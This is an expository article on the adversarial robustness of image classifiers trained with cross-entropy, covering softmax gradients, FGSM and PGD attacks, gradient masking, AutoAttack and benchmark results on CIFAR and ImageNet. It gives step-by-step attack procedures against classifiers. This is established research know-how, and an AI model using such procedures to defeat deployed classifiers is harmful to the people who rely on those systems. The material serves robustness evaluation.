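# Adversarial robustness of classifiers trained with cross-entropy on fine-grained one-hot labels

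## Cross-entropy, one-hot labels and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a class for it from a fixed list, such as "beaver" or "rocket". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. To train one, engineers usually label each of many pictures with one class, then adjust the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it gives each picture's label a high probability. They usually measure how far the network is from this goal with the cross-entropy loss.

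These networks do well on ordinary images, but someone who knows the weights can often make them pick a wrong class by changing an image by an amount too small to see. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its inputs on purpose. The usual loss has no term for robustness. It is computed only on the training images as they are, not on slightly altered versions of them.

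### From a picture to a loss

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers, $x$, and computes from it one score for each of $K$ classes. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, are the logits. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, so a further step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The exponential makes every $p_j$ positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable, and the network predicts it. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities (*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*). Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the gap $z_i - z_j$ equals $\log(p_i/p_j)$.

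The label needs a form that allows comparison with these probabilities. Numbering the classes from 1 to $K$ would put class 3 closer to class 4 than to class 9 for no reason. A one-hot label avoids that: it is a vector $y$ with 1 in the position of the named class and 0 everywhere else. Cross-entropy compares the two vectors. If $c$ is the true class,

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j \log p_j = -\log p_c ,$$

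since the zeros remove every other term. Over a training set of $n$ pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true classes $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{c_i}(x_i).$$

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, means choosing weights that make this average small on unmodified pictures with one-hot labels. In *Softmax*, a University of Illinois lecture, Hasegawa-Johnson derives the same formula by looking for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, assuming the training examples are independent.

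Training works by following gradients, and the gradient of this loss is unusually simple. Substituting the softmax formula into $-\log p_c$ gives

$$L = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} - z_c .$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_j$ is $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is just $p_j$. The second term contributes $-1$ when $j$ is the true class and nothing otherwise, which is $-y_j$. So

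$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j ,$$

predicted probability minus label. Take three classes, logits (2, 1, 0), and let the first class be the true one.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Label | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | −0.335 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The loss is $-\log 0.665$, about 0.41. If the third class were the true one, the same logits would give a loss of 2.41. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. It lowers the second more than the third because the second class has more of the misplaced probability.

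The network in this example already has the right answer, and the loss still calls for a change. That never stops. Written in terms of logit gaps, the loss is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{-(z_c - z_j)}\Big),$$

and every term in the sum is positive, however large the gap. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) brings the loss down to 0.14, and (10, 5, 0) brings it to 0.007. It reaches zero only in the limit, as the gaps between the true class and all the others grow without bound. Dive into Deep Learning draws the consequence for a linear classifier, one whose logits are weighted sums of the inputs. Once some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, multiplying those weights and the added constants by any factor above 1 lowers the loss again. No finite set of weights minimises it, and the multiplication does not change a single decision.

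### Fine labels, coarse labels and the cost of a mistake

A picture of a Persian cat could be labelled "Persian cat", "cat" or "animal". Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, call the choice of how narrow to make the classes label granularity. A fine label names a narrow class, such as "beagle", and a coarse label names a broader class that contains it, such as "dog". The terms are relative, so "dog" is a fine label compared with "animal".

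CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, has both fine and coarse classes. According to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 small colour images in 100 fine classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. The fine classes are grouped into 20 coarse classes of five each. For example, "aquatic mammals" contains beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, and "vehicles 2" contains lawn-mower, rocket, streetcar, tank and tractor. Some of the groupings are rough. Pickup trucks are in "vehicles 1", so mistaking one for a tractor counts as an error between coarse classes, and Krizhevsky acknowledges that mushrooms, which are grouped with fruit and vegetables, are not really either.

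There are two ways to get a coarse prediction from a network with 100 fine outputs. Chen and colleagues take the most probable fine class and look up its group. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, add up the fine probabilities within each group and take the largest total. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a network assigns a picture probabilities of 0.35 for rocket, 0.30 for beaver, 0.25 for otter and 0.10 for seal. Looking up the top class gives "vehicles 2", while adding up the probabilities gives "aquatic mammals" with 0.65.

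The one-hot fine label contains no information about these groups. Any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so otter is as far from beaver as rocket is. The loss doesn't distinguish between otter and rocket either. If two networks each assign 0.6 to beaver for a picture of a beaver, and one gives nearly all the rest to otter while the other gives it to rocket, both have a loss of $-\log 0.6$, about 0.51. The gradient on the logit of the wrong class, otter or rocket, is also about 0.4 in both cases. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) criticizes cross-entropy more generally for ignoring the semantic structure of the labels and treating each class independently.

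A one-hot target assigns zero to every wrong class, but the trained network may still treat those classes differently. Beavers look like otters, so a half-trained network will tend to give a beaver picture a higher probability of being an otter than a rocket. The gradient on each wrong logit equals the probability the network currently gives that class, so training then pushes the otter logit down more strongly than the rocket logit.

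With one-hot labels for 20 coarse classes, confusing a beaver with an otter no longer counts as an error because both belong to the same class, but all confusions between classes are still treated as equally wrong. Soft labels instead spread probability over several classes. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) spreads it according to a class hierarchy, and its soft labels approach one-hot labels as one parameter goes to infinity.

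### Perturbations, budgets and margins

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an input, bounded in size, that someone chooses in order to make the classifier err. For a picture $x$ of class $c$ it has to meet two conditions: the classifier's answer on $x + \delta$ differs from $c$, and the size of $\delta$ does not exceed a limit $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. "Size" needs a definition, and two are common for images:

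$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the most common budget for CIFAR images, 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. A CIFAR image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031 on the rescaled range, lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 on the original scale. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values can change at once. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74. An attacker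 with an L2 budget of that length could instead raise three values from 0 to full brightness and leave the other 3,069 unchanged. Because the two norms permit such different attacks, a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

Both norms only roughly measure whether a person would still see the same thing. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can exceed the budget under either norm, even though a person would see no meaningful difference. Conversely, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier could succeed.

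The margin of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. It appears in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, as the local robust radius, and a correctly classified input is safe at budget $\epsilon$ when its margin is larger than $\epsilon$. Textbooks also use "margin" for the gap between the true class's logit and the highest rival logit. That is a different quantity, and the difference matters for everything that follows. For a linear classifier with a weight vector $w_j$ for each class, the L2 margin of a correctly classified input is

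$$\min_{j \neq c} \frac{z_c - z_j}{\|w_c - w_j\|_2}.$$

Multiplying all the weights and constants of a linear classifier by ten makes the logit gaps ten times larger and lowers the loss. The margin does not change, because the denominator in its formula also becomes ten times larger. No such formula gives the margin of a deep network, and finding it exactly is generally too hard.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. If a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures right and an attack makes it misclassify 9,000 of those, clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy is 5%. The measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* states, because an untried attack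 might cause more errors. Researchers therefore often report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

### Two gradient attacks

Both standard attacks reuse the gradient from training. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (p_j - y_j)\, \nabla_x z_j .$$

An attack uses the same loss as training, but it changes the image to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it.

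Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method:

1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla_x L$ at the original picture.
2. Add $\epsilon$ to every value where $g$ is positive and subtract $\epsilon$ wherever it is negative.
3. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, so that it is still a valid picture.

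The perturbation is $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x$. Close to $x$, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. The L-infinity constraint limits each $\delta_i$ separately to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has magnitude $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. This rule is exactly optimal for a linear score and approximate for any other.

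Goodfellow and colleagues also used this argument to explain why such small changes can have such large effects. Suppose a linear score has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. The attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs, while no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. For a CIFAR image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about $96m$. Random noise is much less effective. If the weights all have similar magnitude, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in a random direction typically shifts the score by less than $2m$, because most of the changes cancel.

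A deep network is not linear, and over the whole budget the first gradient can point the wrong way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues use this form:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
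4. Project: bring any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to the limit, and clip to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

One round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class sister of CIFAR-100, Mądry and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8 and $\alpha$ to 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. They took 7 steps when producing attacked pictures for training and 20 for their hardest test. An attacker can also restart from several random points and count the picture as broken if any run succeeds. For an L2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ when it is too long.

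As written, these attacks are untargeted, so they succeed if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack replaces the true label with a chosen class and steps down the loss instead of up. Both kinds of attack need a gradient that gives a useful direction for changing the input. Some defences disrupt this gradient without eliminating the adversarial perturbations, an effect known as gradient masking.

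### Where the discovery came from

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email could get it past a linear spam filter and leave the message readable. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on one nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of examples, but they had not designed the attack for a nonlinear model. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, describes an attack that was. It follows the classifier's gradient and projects the sample back whenever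 it moves beyond a maximum distance, which is already the core of PGD. The attack evaded nonlinear classifiers and neural networks.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). To understand what image networks had learned, the team searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a picture to another class. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected visible changes to the object or its background. The changes it found were almost invisible. For AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, less than two of the 255 steps. The network classified all the team's examples as "ostrich".

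Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 change that reaches a chosen class, which gives an upper bound on the margin. Biggio and colleagues set a maximum distance and looked for the most confident error within it. They argued that a small shift in the decision threshold easily stops a sample that only just crosses the boundary. PGD and the robust accuracy figures computed with it follow Biggio and colleagues' formulation.

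## How attacks measure robustness and how they can be misled

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy because an attack can fail even when some perturbation within the budget would cause a misclassification.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a formal proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer. Such proofs are still hard to obtain for large networks or large budgets (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*). Where one exists, it limits how much the attacks could have missed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) cites a proven lower bound of 93.32% for one classifier of handwritten digits. The paper's own attacks reduced that classifier's accuracy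 to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is at most 0.64 points lower.

Measured robustness is most suspect when a defence changes the loss or the labels. Both affect how large the logits are and how they vary around an image, and gradient attacks depend on those logits. A new loss can therefore make the gradient less useful to an attack without moving the decision boundary. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), for example, finds that models trained with reinforcement learning have less stable gradient directions from one PGD step to the next. This weakens PGD against them but doesn't show that their margins are larger.

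### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Take a linear classifier with two classes and a CIFAR-sized picture on which the true logit leads by 200. Suppose the entries of the difference between the two weight vectors have an average magnitude of 3. With a budget of 8/255 on each of 3,072 values, an attacker can shift the logit gap by about 289, which turns the lead of 200 into a deficit of 89. So a perturbation exists. PGD on the cross-entropy loss nevertheless goes like this:

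1. The random start changes the lead by only a few units, because most of the random changes cancel.
2. The software subtracts the largest logit from both before taking exponentials, which leaves $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{-200}$, about $10^{-87}$.
3. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the second exponential underflows: it becomes exactly zero.
4. The probabilities are now 1 and 0, the same as the one-hot label. The loss is $-\log 1 = 0$, and the gradient $p_j - y_j$ is zero for both classes.
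5. By the chain rule, the gradient for every pixel value is zero too. The step leaves the picture unchanged, and so does every later step.

More steps or restarts will not help PGD, since one logit leads the other by about 200 at every random start. Dividing both logits by 100 does help, without changing any of the classifier's decisions. The lead drops to 2, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and PGD moves straight to the perturbation.

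Croce and Hein ran this test on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. With the logits scaled down, the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy.

At a lead of about 17, well below 200, the true class's probability already rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Its term in the gradient then disappears, so the attack no longer pushes the true logit down.

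Ordinary training can cause the same failure without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell whether a bubble on a scanned ballot was marked. For one of them, ResNet-20, a small standard network, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero for all 1,000 bubbles they tested. They knew of no earlier case of gradient masking that did not come from a defence. It probably happened because the task is easy. The network classifies nearly every bubble correctly, and larger logit gaps continue to lower the cross-entropy loss after that.

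### Losses on logit differences

An attacker does not have to use the training loss. Carlini and Wagner proposed an alternative in 2017 that contains no exponentials:

$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max_{j \neq c} z_j - z_c .$$

The loss $z_r - z_c$, where $c$ is the correct class and $r$ is its strongest rival, is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient, $\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_c$, does not shrink as the correct class's lead grows. In the linear example, the gradient is the same at a lead of 200 as at a lead of 2, and PGD finds the perturbation.

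In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked the Atzmon defence, which has a clean accuracy of 81.30%, using 100 steps of PGD with two different losses. Robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy but 40.07% with the logit difference. This gap is extreme. On most of the other CIFAR-10 networks they attacked at 8/255, switching from cross-entropy to the logit difference lowered robust accuracy by roughly one to three points, and on three networks robust accuracy rose slightly.

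The Carlini–Wagner loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient as well. Croce and Hein therefore divide by another logit difference. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}, \dots$, their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Multiplying every logit by the same positive factor doesn't change the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. The loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify it for their two-class ballot classifiers.

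### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every defence. Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and halves them at certain checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped rising. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far.

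- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy is untargeted and takes 100 steps. It did best against defences with a random component.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR aims at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. It protects the test against badly scaled logits and against a gradient that favours the wrong rival.
- FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches a target class, again with nine targets. It uses gradients of the logits and often works where masking defeats PGD.
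- Square Attack is a black-box attack: it uses only the classifier's output scores. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries, so masked gradients cannot affect it.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 90 of the 99 on CIFAR-100, which could matter if a defence changes how the network ranks its wrong answers.

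Results for three CIFAR-10 defences, tested with perturbations of up to about 8/255, show why one attack is not enough. One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the logits jump.

| Accuracy (%) | Adversarial training | Atzmon defence | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14 | 81.30 | 79.28 |
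| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 79.67 | 39.99 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28 | 41.16 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 40.73 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 47.99 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 40.22 | 18.50 |

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models that had no random component. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The exception, whose published evaluation used 180 restarts of PGD, was 0.03 points higher. Robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. For adversarial interpolation, which alters the labels as well as the images during training, it fell from 68.7% to 36.45%.

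AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but a paper that uses it may not run the full test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and its figures are about half a point above the leaderboard's. Faulty code can distort results more. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best known result at each budget. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with one library's code and 26% with another's.

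### What an adaptive attack adds

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, whereas an adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of strategies, and broke all of them with adaptive attacks. Most of the thirteen added no robustness over a baseline model. Two of them, error-correcting codes and Max-Mahalanobis centres, replace one-hot labels with other fixed target vectors.

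Nearly all the defence papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined already included an adaptive evaluation, but it often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without fitting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code for reasons why the original attack might have failed, built a loss that gradient descent could optimise, and revised it after each attempt. They needed only existing techniques. For example, if a defence contains a step without a useful derivative, the attacker can run that step unchanged and substitute a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

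Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences had withstood. They attacked the whole defence where possible, including any image preprocessing, and dropped unnecessary loss terms. In complicated defences, they looked for the one or two components the rest depended on. When gradients gave poor directions, they tried black-box methods. They also warned against combining a new defence with adversarial training that uses a weak attack, since many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

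Another of their lessons is that an attack's loss should be consistent, meaning that higher values always indicate a stronger attack. Many evaluations had used losses that were not. Cross-entropy can be inconsistent. With ten classes, a network that gives the true class 0.20 and each of the others about 0.09 is still right, at a loss of 1.61. If it gives the true class 0.45 and one rival 0.50, it is wrong, at a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first outcome, and with 100 classes the probability can be spread over more rivals. The logit difference avoids this problem because its sign shows whether the classifier is wrong.

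No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If they are right, a good AutoAttack score alone cannot establish that an unusual defence is robust.

### Signs of gradient masking

Some results are impossible or nearly impossible if an attack works properly. With an unlimited perturbation budget, an attacker could replace the picture with one from another class, so robust accuracy has to reach zero. Mahmood and colleagues found that it stayed above zero for their convolutional networks and concluded that the attacks were failing.

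PGD should also do at least as well as the one-step fast gradient sign method, because many steps can reach every image that one step can. If PGD fools the classifier on fewer images, its later steps are probably following bad gradients. Similarly, an attacker with access to the weights should do at least as well as a black-box attacker, who has less information. Square Attack, which is black-box, reduces the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 20.44%, while the best gradient attack reduces it only to 32.34%, because the gradients are misleading.

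In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) wrote software that runs checks of this kind. It also flags zero gradients, a loss that is still improving when the attack stops, and an attack that finds an adversarial image but returns a later one that is not adversarial. The PGD implementations in the four most widely used Python attack libraries had this last fault. The researchers caution that passing the checks does not prove robustness, because the checks cover only known failures.

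Established methods need these checks too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and other settings.

### Imbalanced gradients and the errors AutoAttack misses

A gradient can be large and stable and still point an attack in the wrong direction. The gradient of the logit difference has two parts, one that raises the rival logit and one that lowers the true logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when the two conflict and one is much larger. In its toy example, the input is a single number that starts at 0, and the attacker can move it by up to 2 in either direction. Increasing the input lowers both logits at first, but it lowers the true one faster, so the attack moves to +2, where the classifier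 is still right. At −2, the rival logit would have overtaken the true one.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, margin decomposition, uses the first 20 of its 100 steps to attack one part of the difference alone and the remaining 80 to attack the full difference. It switches parts between restarts. On the adversarial interpolation defence, ordinary PGD measured a robust accuracy of 73.05%, while margin decomposition measured 45.07%. For six of 17 defences, margin decomposition lowered robust accuracy by over two percentage points more than the best earlier single untargeted attack. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as one cause of the problem.

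AutoAttack already catches most of these errors, probably because it tries several target classes. It measured adversarial interpolation's robust accuracy at 36.46%. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own, no defence's robust accuracy fell by more than a further 0.40 points.

More recent attacks also find errors that AutoAttack misses, though few on the leading models. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the difference in probabilities, $p_r - p_c$, as the loss. They combined their attack with a targeted Auto-PGD and tested 29 of the top models on RobustBench. Robust accuracy was 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than under AutoAttack on every model, and the tests took a quarter of the time. An ensemble of 17 attacks widened the gap to 0.99 points on one CIFAR-10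 model. The new loss helped most on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In plain PGD, it beat the best older loss there by about 1.3 points on average, compared with at most 0.75 on CIFAR-10. However, it does not fix underflow, because its gradient is also zero once the probabilities round to 1 and 0.

All 29 models were adversarially trained, and for such models the AutoAttack figure seems close to what the best current attacks can achieve. The thirteen broken defences are a reason not to assume that this also holds for a classifier with a new loss or new targets.

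### The standard of evidence

In a 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues asked for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that the attacks had converged, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. The following standard seems reasonable for a proposal that changes the loss or the labels.

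High accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, or under PGD on cross-entropy alone, does not show that a proposed change improves robustness, though low accuracy under either counts against the change because each successful attack finds a real adversarial perturbation. A gain over the same network trained without the change is provisional evidence of improved robustness if it holds under the full AutoAttack at a stated norm and budget. Differences of less than about half a percentage point are too small to rely on, since shortening the attack can produce them.

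The gain is well supported only if it also holds under an adaptive attack with a consistent loss, preferably run by people who did not invent the defence, and shows none of the signs of masking. A formal proof of a lower bound on robustness is even stronger evidence, but only for the perturbation budget it covers.

Recent papers often don't test a defense with AutoAttack or an attack designed for it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) replaces the usual final layer with one that compares the picture to learned examples of each class, and limits how strongly the rest of the network can amplify small changes. On handwritten digits, the model keeps about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of networks without that limit collapses. The paper tests the model with the fast gradient sign method, PGD and a Carlini–Wagner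 attack, and describes its robustness as empirical, not certified. The gain is promising but unconfirmed, because these tests don't include AutoAttack or an attack designed for the new final layer.

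## What happens to a standard classifier under attack

A standard classifier loses all or nearly all of its accuracy at the budgets researchers usually test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a standardly trained network at the bottom of its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings for comparison. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-100 ranking has no such entry, but *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports AutoAttack results for networks trained with cross-entropy on that dataset. The networks in the table, ResNet and WideResNet, are widely used families of image network.

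| Dataset | Network | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 94.78 | 0.00 | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | L2, 0.5 | 94.78 | 0.00 | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.82 | 0 | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.52 | 0.00 | Croce and colleagues |

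An accuracy of 0.00% means that the standard classifier gets none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right under attack. An L2 budget of 0.5 is enough to cause this, although it is less than a third of the length that a full 8/255 perturbation can have. The best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard keeps 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the task itself doesn't force accuracy to zero.

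Doubts about weak attacks do not arise here, since no stronger attack could push these figures below zero.

### Accuracy as the budget grows

The usual perturbation budgets are much larger than an attacker needs. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller ones, averaging the results over five training runs per network. They trained all four networks below with cross-entropy and attacked them with AutoAttack in the L-infinity norm.

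| Dataset and network | No attack (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.15 | 2.74 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-10 | 93.94 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 79.82 | 0.99 | under 0.1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-16-10 | 77.89 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |

An L-infinity attack with a budget of 2/255 makes ResNet-18 misclassify about 97% of the images it had classified correctly, so the margins of those misclassified images are below 2/255. Most of the fall in accuracy therefore happens between zero and a quarter of the usual budget of 8/255.

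The choice of attack matters more at smaller budgets than at 8/255. PGD with 100 steps left ResNet-18 with 8.81% accuracy at 2/255, three times the AutoAttack figure, and 0.65% at 4/255. At 8/255, both attacks reduced accuracy to zero. Comparing two standardly trained networks at 8/255 would therefore show no difference, so a small budget is more informative for testing whether a change in the loss or the labels has moved the margins.

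Attacks on handwritten digits need larger changes to succeed. Khan and colleagues trained a small network with an ordinary cross-entropy output layer on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, and it reached 98.24% clean accuracy. PGD reduced its accuracy to nearly zero only at a budget of about 0.19 to 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale, or roughly 50/255. That is about 25 times the budget that had a similar effect on the CIFAR networks. The digits are almost purely black and white, which probably makes each stroke harder to cancel with small changes.

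### The smallest perturbation that works

An attack can also search for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer, with no budget set in advance. Khan and colleagues ran the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner this way and averaged the lengths. For the cross-entropy network on MNIST the mean was 0.91. On CIFAR-10 it was below 0.194, and on Imagenette, ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it was below 0.387. (The last two are bounds because the exact values belong to a different output layer, which needed clearly longer perturbations than the cross-entropy one.)

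These lengths are easier to judge as a change per value. Dividing by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change:

- On MNIST, with 784 values, it is about 8/255.
- On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values, it is less than 1/255.
- On Imagenette, with 12,288 values, it is also less than 1/255.

On colour photographs, the average successful perturbation is less than one brightness step per value. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so rounding would erase part of such a small change, and an attacker who has to save the picture may need a slightly larger one. The AlexNet perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues were of the same order of magnitude, at just under two steps. All these lengths are upper bounds on the margin.

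### Random changes of the same size

Random noise of the same length rarely does the same damage. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies at an L2 distance of 0.194 from a decision boundary that is flat nearby. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can reach it with a perturbation of length 0.194.

If every value instead changes by 8/255, up or down at random, the perturbation has an L2 length of 1.74, about nine times the distance to the boundary. Most of these changes cancel, as they do for a linear score, so the movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 8/255, or 0.031. Reaching the boundary, 0.194 away, would take a movement of more than six standard deviations, which has a chance of less than one in a billion.

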